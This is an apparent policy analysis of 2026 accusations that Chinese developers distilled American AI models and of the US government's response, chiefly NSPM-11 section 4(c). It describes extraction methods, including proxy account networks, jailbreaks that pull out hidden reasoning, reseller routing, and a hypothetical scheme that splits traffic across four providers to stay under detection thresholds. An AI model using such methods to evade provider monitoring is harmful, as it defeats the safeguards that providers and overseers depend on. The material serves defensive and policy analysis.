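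OpenAI published a new distillation accusation on September 30, this time against Moonshot. It had been disrupting the campaign since July and had logged 16,000 requests for its models' hidden reasoning across 4,000 accounts, according to *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026). OpenAI counted only attempts to extract reasoning, whereas Anthropic's much larger figure covers all exchanges that it attributed to a campaign. OpenAI linked only part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, a qualification that headlines such as *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) left out. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

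### Weighing the attributions

Only the companies hold the logs, where they can see directly that a group of accounts sent an unusual number of similar requests. They have to use names, payments and network addresses to infer who controlled the accounts. It is harder still to establish whether anyone then trained a model on the answers, because a company's record normally ends when it delivers the answer.

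Heavy, repetitive traffic can have causes other than distillation. A developer comparing its own model with Claude will also send thousands of questions in a few narrow fields, and a reseller combines requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic acknowledged in February that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. In September it reported that some accounts in a pool it attributed to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

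The counts also include exchanges that may never have become training data. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges for training. The totals are therefore better evidence of unauthorized access than of how much text went into Chinese models.

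Some of what Anthropic describes is difficult to explain as ordinary use. Someone who wants to know how well Claude performs has little need to use coordinated accounts to make it repeatedly write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Anthropic also says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic's logs contain some of the code used to train SenseTime's model as well as Claude's answers, and Anthropic could see how those answers were used. It did not publish that code. It also published no details of the distillation cases comparable to the domain names and network address it gave for a chain of fake dating apps in the same September document, which outside investigators could look up.

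The companies making the accusations have money at stake because Chinese open-weight models compete with their own. Anthropic was also approaching a public share offering when its letter about Alibaba became known. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well a frontier AI company can defend its lead. An accusation of copying suggests to investors that a cheap rival owes its quality to theft and that Washington may act against it. It also implies that a determined competitor can obtain some of what makes Claude valuable, which may make the company less attractive to them. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's own copyright settlement when covering the February accusations. The settlement is relevant to how much sympathy the company deserves, but it doesn't affect whether its logs are accurate.

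Anthropic's policy preferences are a more direct reason for caution. It had supported export controls on chips all along, and in February it argued that they are working better than they appear to, because distillation explains "in significant part" the accused developers' rapid progress. It added that extraction at scale requires advanced chips. This is only partly convincing, because training a large student model on the answers does require chips, but collecting them through an API takes little computing power.

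The usual reply to such doubts is that separate companies reported the same thing and the government later agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic both accused DeepSeek in February, and by the end of September both had accused Moonshot. On September 8, three US agencies issued a joint advisory listing six developers that they said "extracted billions of tokens", according to Caixin Global (2026). Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list of seven. StepFun is not, which suggests that the agencies had at least one source besides Anthropic's reports.

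This agreement lends the claims some support, but the sources are not fully independent. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities. One company's suspicion can therefore prompt another to look for the same accounts, and the government may be partly repeating what the companies told it. Just Security noted after the White House's April memorandum that the debate had rested on corporate disclosures and that the public record was thin.

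The best outside check is the Reuters review of Chinese documents from November. As republished by AsiaOne, it found that Chinese organizations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models. Because this evidence comes from Chinese sources and doesn't depend on server logs, it makes the general accusation much more credible, though it can't confirm that Alibaba sent 151 million requests or that a particular account belonged to Moonshot.

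The companies' accounts give less support to the White House's July charge that Moonshot had distilled Fable. Greg Brockman of OpenAI would not confirm it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's activity mainly as a campaign against Anthropic's Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up and switched to weaker targets. The government may have information about Moonshot that is not in Anthropic's report.

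### What the companies asked for

Anthropic made its first appeal in the February post. It wrote that no company could solve the problem alone and called for a coordinated response from AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers. It also argued for chip controls but did not request sanctions or a new law against distillation. In its threat report, Google did not ask the government for anything. It said that it was sharing its findings to raise awareness among other organizations that run their own models, and that extraction could lead to account takedowns and legal action.

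By June, Anthropic's requests had become more specific. In its letter about Alibaba, it asked Congress to limit China's access to advanced American computing power and to clarify antitrust law, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), which summarized a Financial Times report. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, so someone might accuse OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of colluding if they agree on whom to cut off or how to screen accounts. With clearer rules, they would know how far they can go in sharing information about suspicious traffic.

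By April the companies were already exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to The Next Web. In a brief on distillation, the Forum called the chain of thought a prime target and warned that a distilled model may lack appropriate safety measures. OpenAI and Anthropic had made the same safety argument in February. This argument gives the government a reason to intervene other than protecting company revenue.

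### The White House memorandum of April 23

Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, responded with NSTM-4, a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies titled *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. He wrote that the government had information about industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities "principally based in China". With this phrase, he neither ruled out actors in other countries nor accused the Chinese state of directing the campaigns. According to Kratsios, the entities used proxy accounts to avoid detection and used jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions.

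Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarizes Kratsios as arguing that distilled models fall short of the originals but perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost. He also warned that distillers can remove security protections, as well as mechanisms meant to keep a model ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking". Anthropic had made the point about security protections in February, but not the one about neutrality and truth-seeking, which reflects the Trump administration's own concerns about AI.

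The memorandum contains four commitments:

- The government will share information with American AI companies about the campaigns' tactics and the actors behind them.
- It will help private companies coordinate against the campaigns.
- It will work with industry on best practices for identifying industrial-scale distillation, limiting it and repairing the damage.
- It will explore measures to hold foreign actors accountable.

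The last commitment is the weakest, because an agency can explore measures indefinitely without adopting any. The Next Web described NSTM-4 as a policy statement rather than an executive order or binding regulation, and reported that no sanctions or Entity List additions came with it. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, noted that Kratsios had not addressed the link between distillation and access to advanced chips or specified how the government would hold anyone accountable. Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing may have encouraged restraint, since Axios observed that the accusation could complicate the trip.

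Kratsios also accepted distillation as a normal technique, calling it a "vital part" of the competitive AI ecosystem. He used the word "unacceptable" only for efforts to undermine American research and development, as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. When he accused Moonshot in July, he again praised legitimate distillation, this time for helping to make smaller, more efficient models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes this praise and suggests that the distinction could let the administration act against particular Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general.

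In practice, the distinction depends on how a developer gets its material and on what scale. A company may plainly distill its own model but not use thousands of false accounts to copy Claude. Many cases are less clear. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers, for example, worked on a small scale and published what they did. An American start-up could break the same terms of use as Moonshot, but NSTM-4's accusations and promise of accountability concern foreign actors.

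### Requests and policy compared

NSTM-4 came ten weeks after OpenAI's memo, and Trump signed NSPM-11 six weeks after that. The table compares Anthropic's and Google's disclosures with the two government documents.

| Subject | Companies | NSTM-4 (April 23) | NSPM-11 (June 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing intelligence | Anthropic called for a response that included policymakers and was already giving indicators to authorities | Agencies will tell companies about actors and tactics | Agencies will form partnerships with willing companies |
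| Coordination among companies | Anthropic called for joint action in February and clearer antitrust rules on June 10 | The government will help companies coordinate | The partnerships are between companies and government |
| Defensive methods | Anthropic and Google described their own and did not ask for federal guidance | Government and industry will develop best practices | Officials will work with companies on security protocols |
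| Chip controls | Anthropic supported them in February and asked Congress to use them in June | No measures | The Commerce Department, which runs them, is not an addressee |
| Penalties | Anthropic and Google requested none in February | The government will explore measures | None |

The overlap is greatest on sharing information and coordinating defenses. The companies' February disclosures were about copying, but GovExec's account of NSPM-11 suggests the focus had broadened somewhat by June, since Trump told officials to help prevent the theft and compromise of models as well as their copying.

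How the companies' reports reached Congress is well documented. OpenAI wrote to the House select committee, and Mahmood cited that letter in his testimony a week before NSTM-4. OpenAI and Anthropic executives also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected distillation from China, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its sanctions bill on April 22.

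The evidence that the companies' reports influenced the White House is circumstantial. Anthropic said in February that it was giving indicators to "relevant authorities", without naming them, and Kratsios did not identify the source of the government's information in the passages that news reports quoted. He did use the phrase "industrial-scale campaigns" two months after Anthropic had used it to accuse the Chinese developers. NSPM-11's term "distillation attacks" had also already appeared in the titles or text of both Anthropic's and Google's reports. Officials had probably read these widely publicized documents, but the shared wording does not show that they adopted the companies' requests.

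There are also reasons to doubt that the companies dictated the policy. Sacks had made the accusation against DeepSeek from the White House more than a year before NSTM-4, although OpenAI's private warnings may have reached him first. The April memorandum does not include strong chip controls, Anthropic's most consistent demand. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai nonetheless see coordinated action by government and industry, which they attribute to American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models. The documents are consistent with that interpretation, but they are equally consistent with the administration having its own worries about China and finding the companies' reports useful.

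Anthropic's letter about Alibaba is dated five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, so neither the letter nor its antitrust request can have prompted the memorandum. White House policy may instead have influenced the letter. Once Kratsios had promised to help companies coordinate, Anthropic could ask Congress to remove a legal obstacle to coordination the White House had already endorsed.

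## What the memorandum orders

Section 4(c), the only part of NSPM-11 that mentions distillation, is three sentences and about 120 words long. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described the memorandum as focusing "heavily" on protecting American models from foreign adversaries, which seems somewhat overstated given how short the section is. Other provisions, on intelligence, security practices and testing, may help indirectly, but most concern AI that the government uses.

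### The order in section 4(c)

In NSPM-11, Trump gives four officials 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies". They are the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence, and the director of the NSA, who is to act "through the AI Security Center". They must consult Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, who wrote the April memorandum on distillation. The partnerships are meant to help secure "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", and distillation is the one threat Trump singles out.

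The second sentence lists six kinds of help that the partnerships "may include". Under the third, agencies are to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable", so that, for example, the NSA and the Energy Department don't separately ask one company for the same records. Only the partnerships are compulsory, and the four officials choose which companies to approach, what to offer and how much.

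Trump also did not require them to report on the results. Elsewhere in the memorandum he orders officials to submit new security practices and testing methods to the White House for review, but section 4(c) has no such step. A few signed agreements would therefore probably be enough to meet the deadline, even if American models became no harder to distill.

The AI Security Center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defense contractors, other companies and federal agencies, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* By October 2026, the NSA website listed a "Super Intelligence Security Center" there instead. This is probably the same office renamed, although the agency's October 20 press release does not mention a change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) concluded that NSPM-11 formally makes the office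 the center of AI defense for the national security agencies. That goes slightly beyond the text. Trump mentions the office once, in section 4(c), and gives the wider security and testing tasks to the NSA director without saying which office should do the work.

The Next Web criticized the administration's approach as "voluntary for the companies, mandatory for the agencies", and that description is accurate for section 4(c). A participating company may also accept some kinds of help and decline others.

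*From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that the partnerships tie AI developers, cloud companies and data center operators more closely to the security agencies. It predicts that companies will lose discretion over safety limits, their choice of partners and how they make their technology available. Section 4(c) gives the government no power over any of these, but a company that came to depend on the NSA's warnings might still hesitate to displease the agency, so the prediction has some plausibility.

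Nguyen, the former NSA official, thinks the government wants influence over companies whose technology it cannot build itself. He and Horowitz describe help against distillation as one of the incentives the government offers, alongside lucrative contracts. But Trump attached no conditions to that help, which limits its value as a bargaining tool. A company can receive it without having a government contract or giving the government anything in return.

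### Six kinds of help

Sharing threat intelligence is the measure most directly useful against distillation. The NSA collects foreign communications, so it may be able to learn who controls a group of suspicious accounts, which companies can only infer, or whether a developer is storing the models' answers for training. The agency could also connect incidents that look minor to each company alone. If one developer divides its requests among Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, an agency that hears from all three companies can notice that the requests come from the same network addresses.

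Secrecy makes it harder to give companies useful warnings. A company needs specific addresses to block, but including them in a warning may reveal how the NSA got them. The information also goes out of date quickly, because an operator who loses an account can open another.

Companies take a risk when they share information with the government. Their logs contain ordinary customers' requests, especially where a reseller mixes those with a distiller's. Section 4(c) gives companies no new legal permission to hand over such records, and under section 7 they could not use the memorandum in court to make agencies protect what they receive. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out its policy as written. His concern is the military's responsible use of AI, but trust matters here too because a voluntary partnership depends on companies' willingness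 to share.

In a joint red-team exercise, testers play the attacker to find weaknesses. To test defenses against distillation, they could try to make a model write out the reasoning that its developer normally hides. They could also test the company's monitoring by opening accounts through resellers, dividing their questions among the accounts and counting how many answers they collect before anyone notices.

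Anthropic's June figures for Alibaba show why the monitoring needs such a test. They work out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy legitimate customer might easily send. If the operators spread the traffic evenly, only a very low daily limit on each account would have stopped them, and Anthropic would have needed to spot the pattern across accounts. After the test, the testers could train a small student model on the answers they collected and measure how much it improved. The company would then know which kinds of answers most need protection.

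Trump limits joint research to projects "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". This could mean work that requires secret intelligence, or data from several competing companies. One useful project would be to develop a reliable way to tell, from a finished model's behavior, whether its developer had trained it on outputs from Claude or ChatGPT, which would help fill the gap in the companies' evidence about training. Such research is unlikely to produce results quickly, and the October deadline applies only to developing the partnerships.

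The other three kinds of help mainly address insiders and intruders. Vetting personnel, for example, can keep a company from hiring someone who would copy a model's parameters for a foreign government. The NSA said in December that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the companies on defenses (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Vetting could also help a little against distillation, since an employee might tell a distiller which patterns of use trigger a ban. But most distillers can work through an account, without help from anyone inside the company.

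Data center security protects the machines that hold a model's parameters and keeps the service running. The Next Web mentions Iranian drone strikes earlier in 2026 that cut power to Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Those sites might not qualify for help under section 4(c), where Trump refers to "our Nation's data centers". In any case, distillers want the data center to work normally, because they collect the answers it produces.

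The last measure is technical support like that given to the Defense Industrial Base, the companies that supply the military. The NSA already offers these companies free resources through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Under section 4(c), an AI company could get similar support without being a defense contractor. This may be the easiest help for the NSA to provide quickly, because the office and services already exist. It is also among the less relevant to distillation, because network defenses of this kind keep out intruders but don't stop customers from distilling a model.

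### Intelligence, security practices and testing

Several other provisions could support the partnerships. The table gives their deadlines, counted from the signing on June 5, 2026.

| Provision | Responsible officials | Due | Review or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(d): classified annex | None named | September 3 | Classified |
| 4(c): partnerships with companies | Secretaries of war and energy, director of national intelligence, NSA director | October 3 | No report required |
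| 4(e): intelligence on foreign AI | Director of national intelligence | None | Findings go to allies "as appropriate" |
| 4(e): strategy for allies | Secretary of state | None | No publication required |
| 5(e): baseline security practices | Director of national intelligence, secretary of war, NSA director | October 3 | White House review before publication |
| 5(f): testing methods | Secretary of war, through the NSA director, and director of national intelligence | October 3 | White House review before publication, "where appropriate" |

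In section 4(e), Trump orders the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. The order covers the whole "AI technology stack", which section 6 defines to include "data pipelines and labeling systems" as well as chips and models. A developer that trains on Claude's answers has to store, filter and format them in its data pipeline. American intelligence agencies could therefore look there for direct evidence of such training, which AI companies can rarely get from their own logs.

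The secretary of state must develop a strategy for working with allies on these threats and sharing the findings. Other governments' cooperation would help because a distiller can reach an American model through a reseller or server in a third country. Horizon notes that this is the State Department's only formal task in the memorandum. Trump set no deadline and did not specify what allies should do.

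The Fudan scholars object that the assessments will become a tool for labeling foreign technology as risky and mobilizing allies against it. They have reason to think so, because Trump wants the findings shared "to address these threats", and the threats he lists include those to "economic security" and "strategic competitiveness". A cheap Chinese model could count as a threat to American competitiveness even if its developer had never distilled anything. However, governments routinely share intelligence to win support, and allies can judge for themselves any evidence Washington shows them.

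Section 5(e) calls for a joint strategy on AI risk and for guidance that sets minimum security practices. Trump says the purpose is to protect "America's most critical AI systems", but the practices are for "the national security enterprise", which he defines as the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. The NSA director acts here as "National Manager", the official responsible for the security of classified and military networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a separate cybersecurity memorandum describes that role as covering national security systems across the government. These systems do not include a public API that gives ordinary customers access to Claude or ChatGPT.

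Agencies could still use contracts to make AI companies follow the practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policy's four pillars to become contract requirements, and says the security and testing provisions are likely to affect what agencies buy. An agency might, for instance, require a supplier to monitor all its services for distillation, including those it sells to the public. Section 5(e) doesn't require agencies to do this, and they may care only about the copy of the model they use themselves.

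It is also unclear whether distillation is a security failure as the memorandum defines it. Trump defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. Distillation ordinarily leaves a model intact and available, and whether it breaches confidentiality depends on what the distiller gets. Hidden reasoning is confidential, so extracting it fits the definition. But the company chose to sell ordinary answers, and the breach lies in what the customer does with them afterward. If officials draft the baseline practices strictly around this definition, they could leave out a large part of the problem.

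The testing methods under section 5(f) have a similarly indirect connection. They are for checking the AI systems that national security agencies use, including "high-security" ones. They could have two uses against distillation, though Trump mentions neither. Testers could find out whether a model reveals its hidden reasoning under pressure, which could help a company protect its public service. They could also check whether a model that an agency wants to adopt lacks safeguards, which OpenAI and Anthropic describe as a danger of distilled models.

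Several commentators welcomed the emphasis on testing. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the call for "rigorous security and functionality measures" as a departure from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, is quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* as saying the memorandum emphasizes "the right things", but he warns against speed without proper testing. The deadlines support his warning, since agencies had 120 days to update their buying procedures so that they can adopt new models rapidly, while officials had the same 120 days to submit testing methods for review. An agency that met its deadline could therefore be buying models faster before the government had settled on common tests for them.

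In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC criticizes Trump for rescinding a detailed framework of prohibited uses and minimum safeguards without replacing it. The memorandum partly addresses this by ordering a strategy for managing risk in section 5(e) and a separate policy on how agencies govern their use of AI in section 3(c). But Trump left the contents of both to officials. The guidance under section 5(e) is also about securing AI systems, and a well-secured system can still violate the rights of the people an agency uses it on. EPIC's criticism of the text is still valid, although the later policies could remedy some of the problems it describes.

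The classified annex may contain instructions that would change this account. Trump says only that it will "address sensitive national security issues". He does not name its subjects or the officials who must write it. It was due a month before the partnerships, so officials could have used it in setting them up. It might tell agencies which foreign developers to watch, or it might not concern distillation at all. The omissions discussed below are omissions from the public text.

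### What the public text leaves out

Section 4(c) does not mention China or use the word "foreign". Read literally, it lets agencies help OpenAI against a start-up in California as readily as against Moonshot, if the start-up's conduct counts as a malicious distillation attack. The memorandum's general references to adversaries suggest that this was not the aim.

In OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge*, the analyst Emilio Iasiello praises NSPM-11 for recognizing a geopolitical contest in which China is the main rival. Trump does describe competitors who are developing military AI, but he does not name China. Iasiello also credits the memorandum with repeatedly advocating "incident response capabilities". Trump defines "AI incident response" in section 6 but never uses the term in an order. The public text does not specify whom a company should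 call if it discovers a large extraction campaign, or how fast any agency must react.

Trump defines eleven terms in that section, including "steerability" and "chain of command", but not "malicious distillation attack". "Malicious" is the difficult word because it could refer to breaking a company's terms of use, hiding one's identity, collecting answers on a huge scale or working for a foreign government. The phrase may or may not cover the Shanghai researchers who openly trained a model on o1's answers. It more plausibly covers a developer that uses thousands of false accounts, but the text does not settle either case.

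Bluhm (2026), in *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement*, notes that presidential directives rarely mention specific attack techniques. He reads the reference to distillation as recognition that AI systems are strategic assets and targets. Bluhm was writing for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security and gains from such recognition, but his observation about the unusual wording is fair. His title goes further than section 4(c), which requires agencies to offer partnerships but places no requirements on the companies that build the models.

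The lack of a definition of "malicious" does limited harm for now because nobody faces punishment under section 4(c), though it would be a serious defect in a criminal law or a sanctions order. Companies and agencies must still interpret the word when they decide what to share. With a broad interpretation, a company might pass on records of customers who were testing its model or doing academic research, while a narrow one could exclude the early, small-scale activity that reveals a campaign before it grows.

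The section imposes no duties on companies. They do not have to report a distillation campaign, verify their customers' identities or keep logs for a minimum period. This lets companies adapt their defenses without waiting for a regulator, but it also means that one careless company can give a distiller what the others have refused to sell.

The memorandum also does not penalize the distillers. The think tank IAPS had argued before the signing that industry defenses alone cannot solve the problem of coordination or "impose the costs required to alter adversary incentives". Section 4(c) begins to address coordination, at least between companies and agencies, but not adversary incentives. Kratsios had promised in April to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable, but Trump did not act on that promise in the public text. The secretary of the treasury, whose department administers financial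 sanctions, and the attorney general both received the memorandum, but it assigns neither of them a task aimed at distillers.

Trump also set aside no money for the partnerships, so the agencies must pay for them from their existing budgets or ask Congress for more. They may also lack staff. Horizon, which runs fellowships for people entering government, says that some agencies with important roles have only a handful of full-time employees working on AI. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into law and to fund expert staff, computing power and independent testing. A statute would also outlast Trump's presidency. Nguyen's list of priorities does not specifically include the partnerships against distillation, so Congress could follow his advice and still leave section 4(c) without dedicated funding.

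The Commerce Department's omission is the hardest to explain. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has voluntary agreements with the leading American developers and has evaluated DeepSeek's V4 model. Horizon reports that the center's small part in the administration's June directives surprised some people. Under Biden's rescinded memorandum, the center's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, was to advise developers on safety and security and be the main channel for recommendations to them, according to R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*. Trump instead gave the new partnerships to defense, energy and intelligence officials, who have better access to secret information about foreign developers, although the civilian center had a working relationship with the companies.

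Commerce can also impose export controls, which are more forceful than anything section 4(c) offers. On June 12, a week after the signing, it told Anthropic that two of the company's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were subject to export controls for all foreign users, according to press reports cited by the Fudan scholars. Anthropic then disabled access to both models worldwide and consulted the department about restoring it. Such an order can stop distillation through a model's API, at least temporarily, but it also cuts off every legitimate customer.

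Commerce keeps its powers despite the omission. Section 7 preserves each department's legal authority, and agencies can still include Commerce in their work with industry. In October the NSA's security center and the Commerce Department's AI standards center issued joint guidance on a different problem, AI agents that act outside their users' intentions. Commerce can therefore take part in the effort against distillation, but Trump did not order it to, and the four officials responsible for the partnerships do not have to consult it.

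## Partnerships and information sharing since June 2026

Section 4(c) gave officials until October 3, 2026, to develop partnerships with AI companies. Such partnerships could help detect distillers who spread their requests over several AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers, each of which may see only ordinary traffic on its own. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese developers do this "to avoid single-point detection".

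### A campaign split four ways

Suppose that four companies sell access to comparable models, and that each investigates any group of linked accounts that sends more than 50,000 exchanges a day on a narrow range of subjects. An operator wants 160,000 exchanges a day. It opens 400 accounts with each company and sends 100 exchanges a day through each account, which comes to 40,000 per company. Nobody investigates, because every company sees only 80% of its limit. In total, the operator is sending more than three times that limit, and in 30 days it collects 4.8 million exchanges. (All these numbers are invented.)

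The companies could find the operator without sharing any prompts. If each listed the payment cards, network addresses and daily totals of its busier account groups, the same cards might appear on all four lists.

Sharing only confirmed cases would not help, because no company has confirmed any. The companies would have to exchange details of groups that are merely unusual. If they listed every group above 25,000 exchanges a day, the operator would appear on all four lists, but so might a software firm comparing models before choosing one. Someone would still have to investigate both, and each company would have told its rivals about a real customer.

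The agencies also describe automated failover, in which a distiller's software switches to another route when a company blocks the one it is using. If the first company in the example closed its 400 accounts, the operator could divide those 40,000 exchanges among the other three companies, and each would then receive about 53,300 a day, which is above the limit. A careful operator would send slightly fewer to avoid detection. But if the first company shared the card details with the others, they could look for the operator without waiting for it to exceed a limit.

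Resellers make the comparison harder. According to the advisory, some intermediaries automatically obscure information about their users, so the cards and addresses on the four lists might belong to the reseller rather than the user. The agencies therefore recommend comparing activity across cloud platforms and intermediaries as well as AI companies.

### Existing channels

Three existing or planned channels connect AI companies with one another or with the government, but the federal clearinghouse was not designed for distillation.

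| Channel | Information | Direction | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA partnerships under section 4(c) | Threat intelligence, and possibly account records in return | NSA to companies, and possibly back | None specified in the memorandum |
| Frontier Model Forum | Signs of fraudulent account networks, distillers' methods | Between member companies | Members' own agreement, with no antitrust exemption written for distillation |
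| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Software flaws and repairs | Among AI developers, agencies and operators of essential services | Not explained at the launch |

The NSA announced its AI Security Center in 2023, and much of the center's early public work was general advice. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which it published with CISA, the FBI and allied agencies, covers topics such as securing APIs and protecting model parameters. Such guidance is public and reveals nothing about companies' customers. The partnerships in section 4(c) could involve much more sensitive exchanges.

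In NSPM-11, as published by the White House, Trump tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies. Agencies can make exceptions of up to a year, including for "threat intelligence sharing". An agency could use this exception to keep exchanging warnings with Anthropic despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

Companies can deal with each other directly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities specific to frontier AI. The agreement seems to have had limited effect on distillation at first. Just Security cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that members were sharing little about it because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

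Trump ordered the clearinghouse on June 2, three days before he signed NSPM-11. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the treasury secretary 30 days to form it with the NSA, CISA and other offices. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, twelve days late. It is meant to help AI developers and providers of essential services share information on software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

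The order covers finding and patching software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in code that let an intruder do something the owner did not intend. It does not mention distillation, which requires no such mistake because the model is working as designed when it answers a paying customer. Gold Eagle may still get companies and agencies used to exchanging sensitive findings. Anthropic was expected to join, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), but the administration had not said which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect the data. In August, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what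 to patch first.

### What agencies have done under section 4(c)

The September advisory is the most substantial public result so far. The NSA, CISA and FBI published it 25 days before the deadline for the partnerships, and it cites both NSPM-11 and the April memorandum NSTM-4, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. The agencies evidently saw the advisory as part of the same policy as the two memoranda.

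But the advisory is public, so the accused developers can read it too, and the agencies had reason to leave out details that would help a company block particular accounts. The agencies called for companies to share information with each other, but SecureWorld points out that they did not specify who should organize this or what legal protection the participants would need. MeriTalk quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urging AI companies "to take immediate steps to safeguard their platforms", but he did not offer them any particular help.

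No signed partnership agreement under section 4(c) is publicly known, nor is any list of participating companies, staffing figure, joint red-team exercise against distillation, or statement by the War or Energy Department about its share of the work. This is only weak evidence that the officials missed their deadline, because Trump did not require a report and neither the NSA nor the companies have much reason to tell distillers what they are working on together.

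The NSA deals with AI companies on other matters. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The program appears to be the one Trump ordered on June 2. Under that order, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order is more specific than section 4(c) because it calls for confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual property protections.

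*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google also told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI standards center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and intelligence officials feared China might steal it.

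This episode suggests that private cooperation can work without a new law, but it also gives companies a reason to be careful. VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A company that reports a large extraction campaign admits that its defenses failed, and it may hesitate to do so if the same agency can delay its next release.

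Two of the officials responsible for the partnerships have since publicly praised cooperation. On December 5, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called it "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security", but he was responding to the encryption findings. On December 8, the NSA told Lotz that it was working with the companies so that "we can collectively defend" against foreign intelligence services. That aim matches the purpose of section 4(c) fairly closely, but the quoted statement does not mention the section, distillation or any company by name.

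The NSA's statement also appeared to answer reports that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The possible rules included security clearances for some researchers and a requirement to show the NSA significant code-breaking findings first. The statement is therefore better evidence of contact between the agency and the companies than of a joint program against distillation.

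Trump has chosen Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force", which may eventually coordinate this work. In October, CISA had no visible role in what was apparently the same task force (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Leaving CISA out would be a disadvantage because it routinely exchanges warnings with private companies.

### Why competitors' lawyers hesitate

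Under American antitrust law, courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing agreements. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. According to Just Security, companies could probably defend narrow exchanges of security information under this rule. But lawyers would have to examine each arrangement separately, and a distiller can change accounts before they finish.

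One antitrust concern is that the lists in the four-company example would reveal some legitimate customers and how much each one uses a rival's model, which would be useful to a competitor's sales staff. Another is that if all four companies then closed the same customer's accounts, the customer could accuse them of organizing a boycott. An innocent start-up that competes with all four would have a particularly strong complaint. A successful antitrust plaintiff can collect three times its losses, so a cautious lawyer may advise against an exchange even if it is probably legal.

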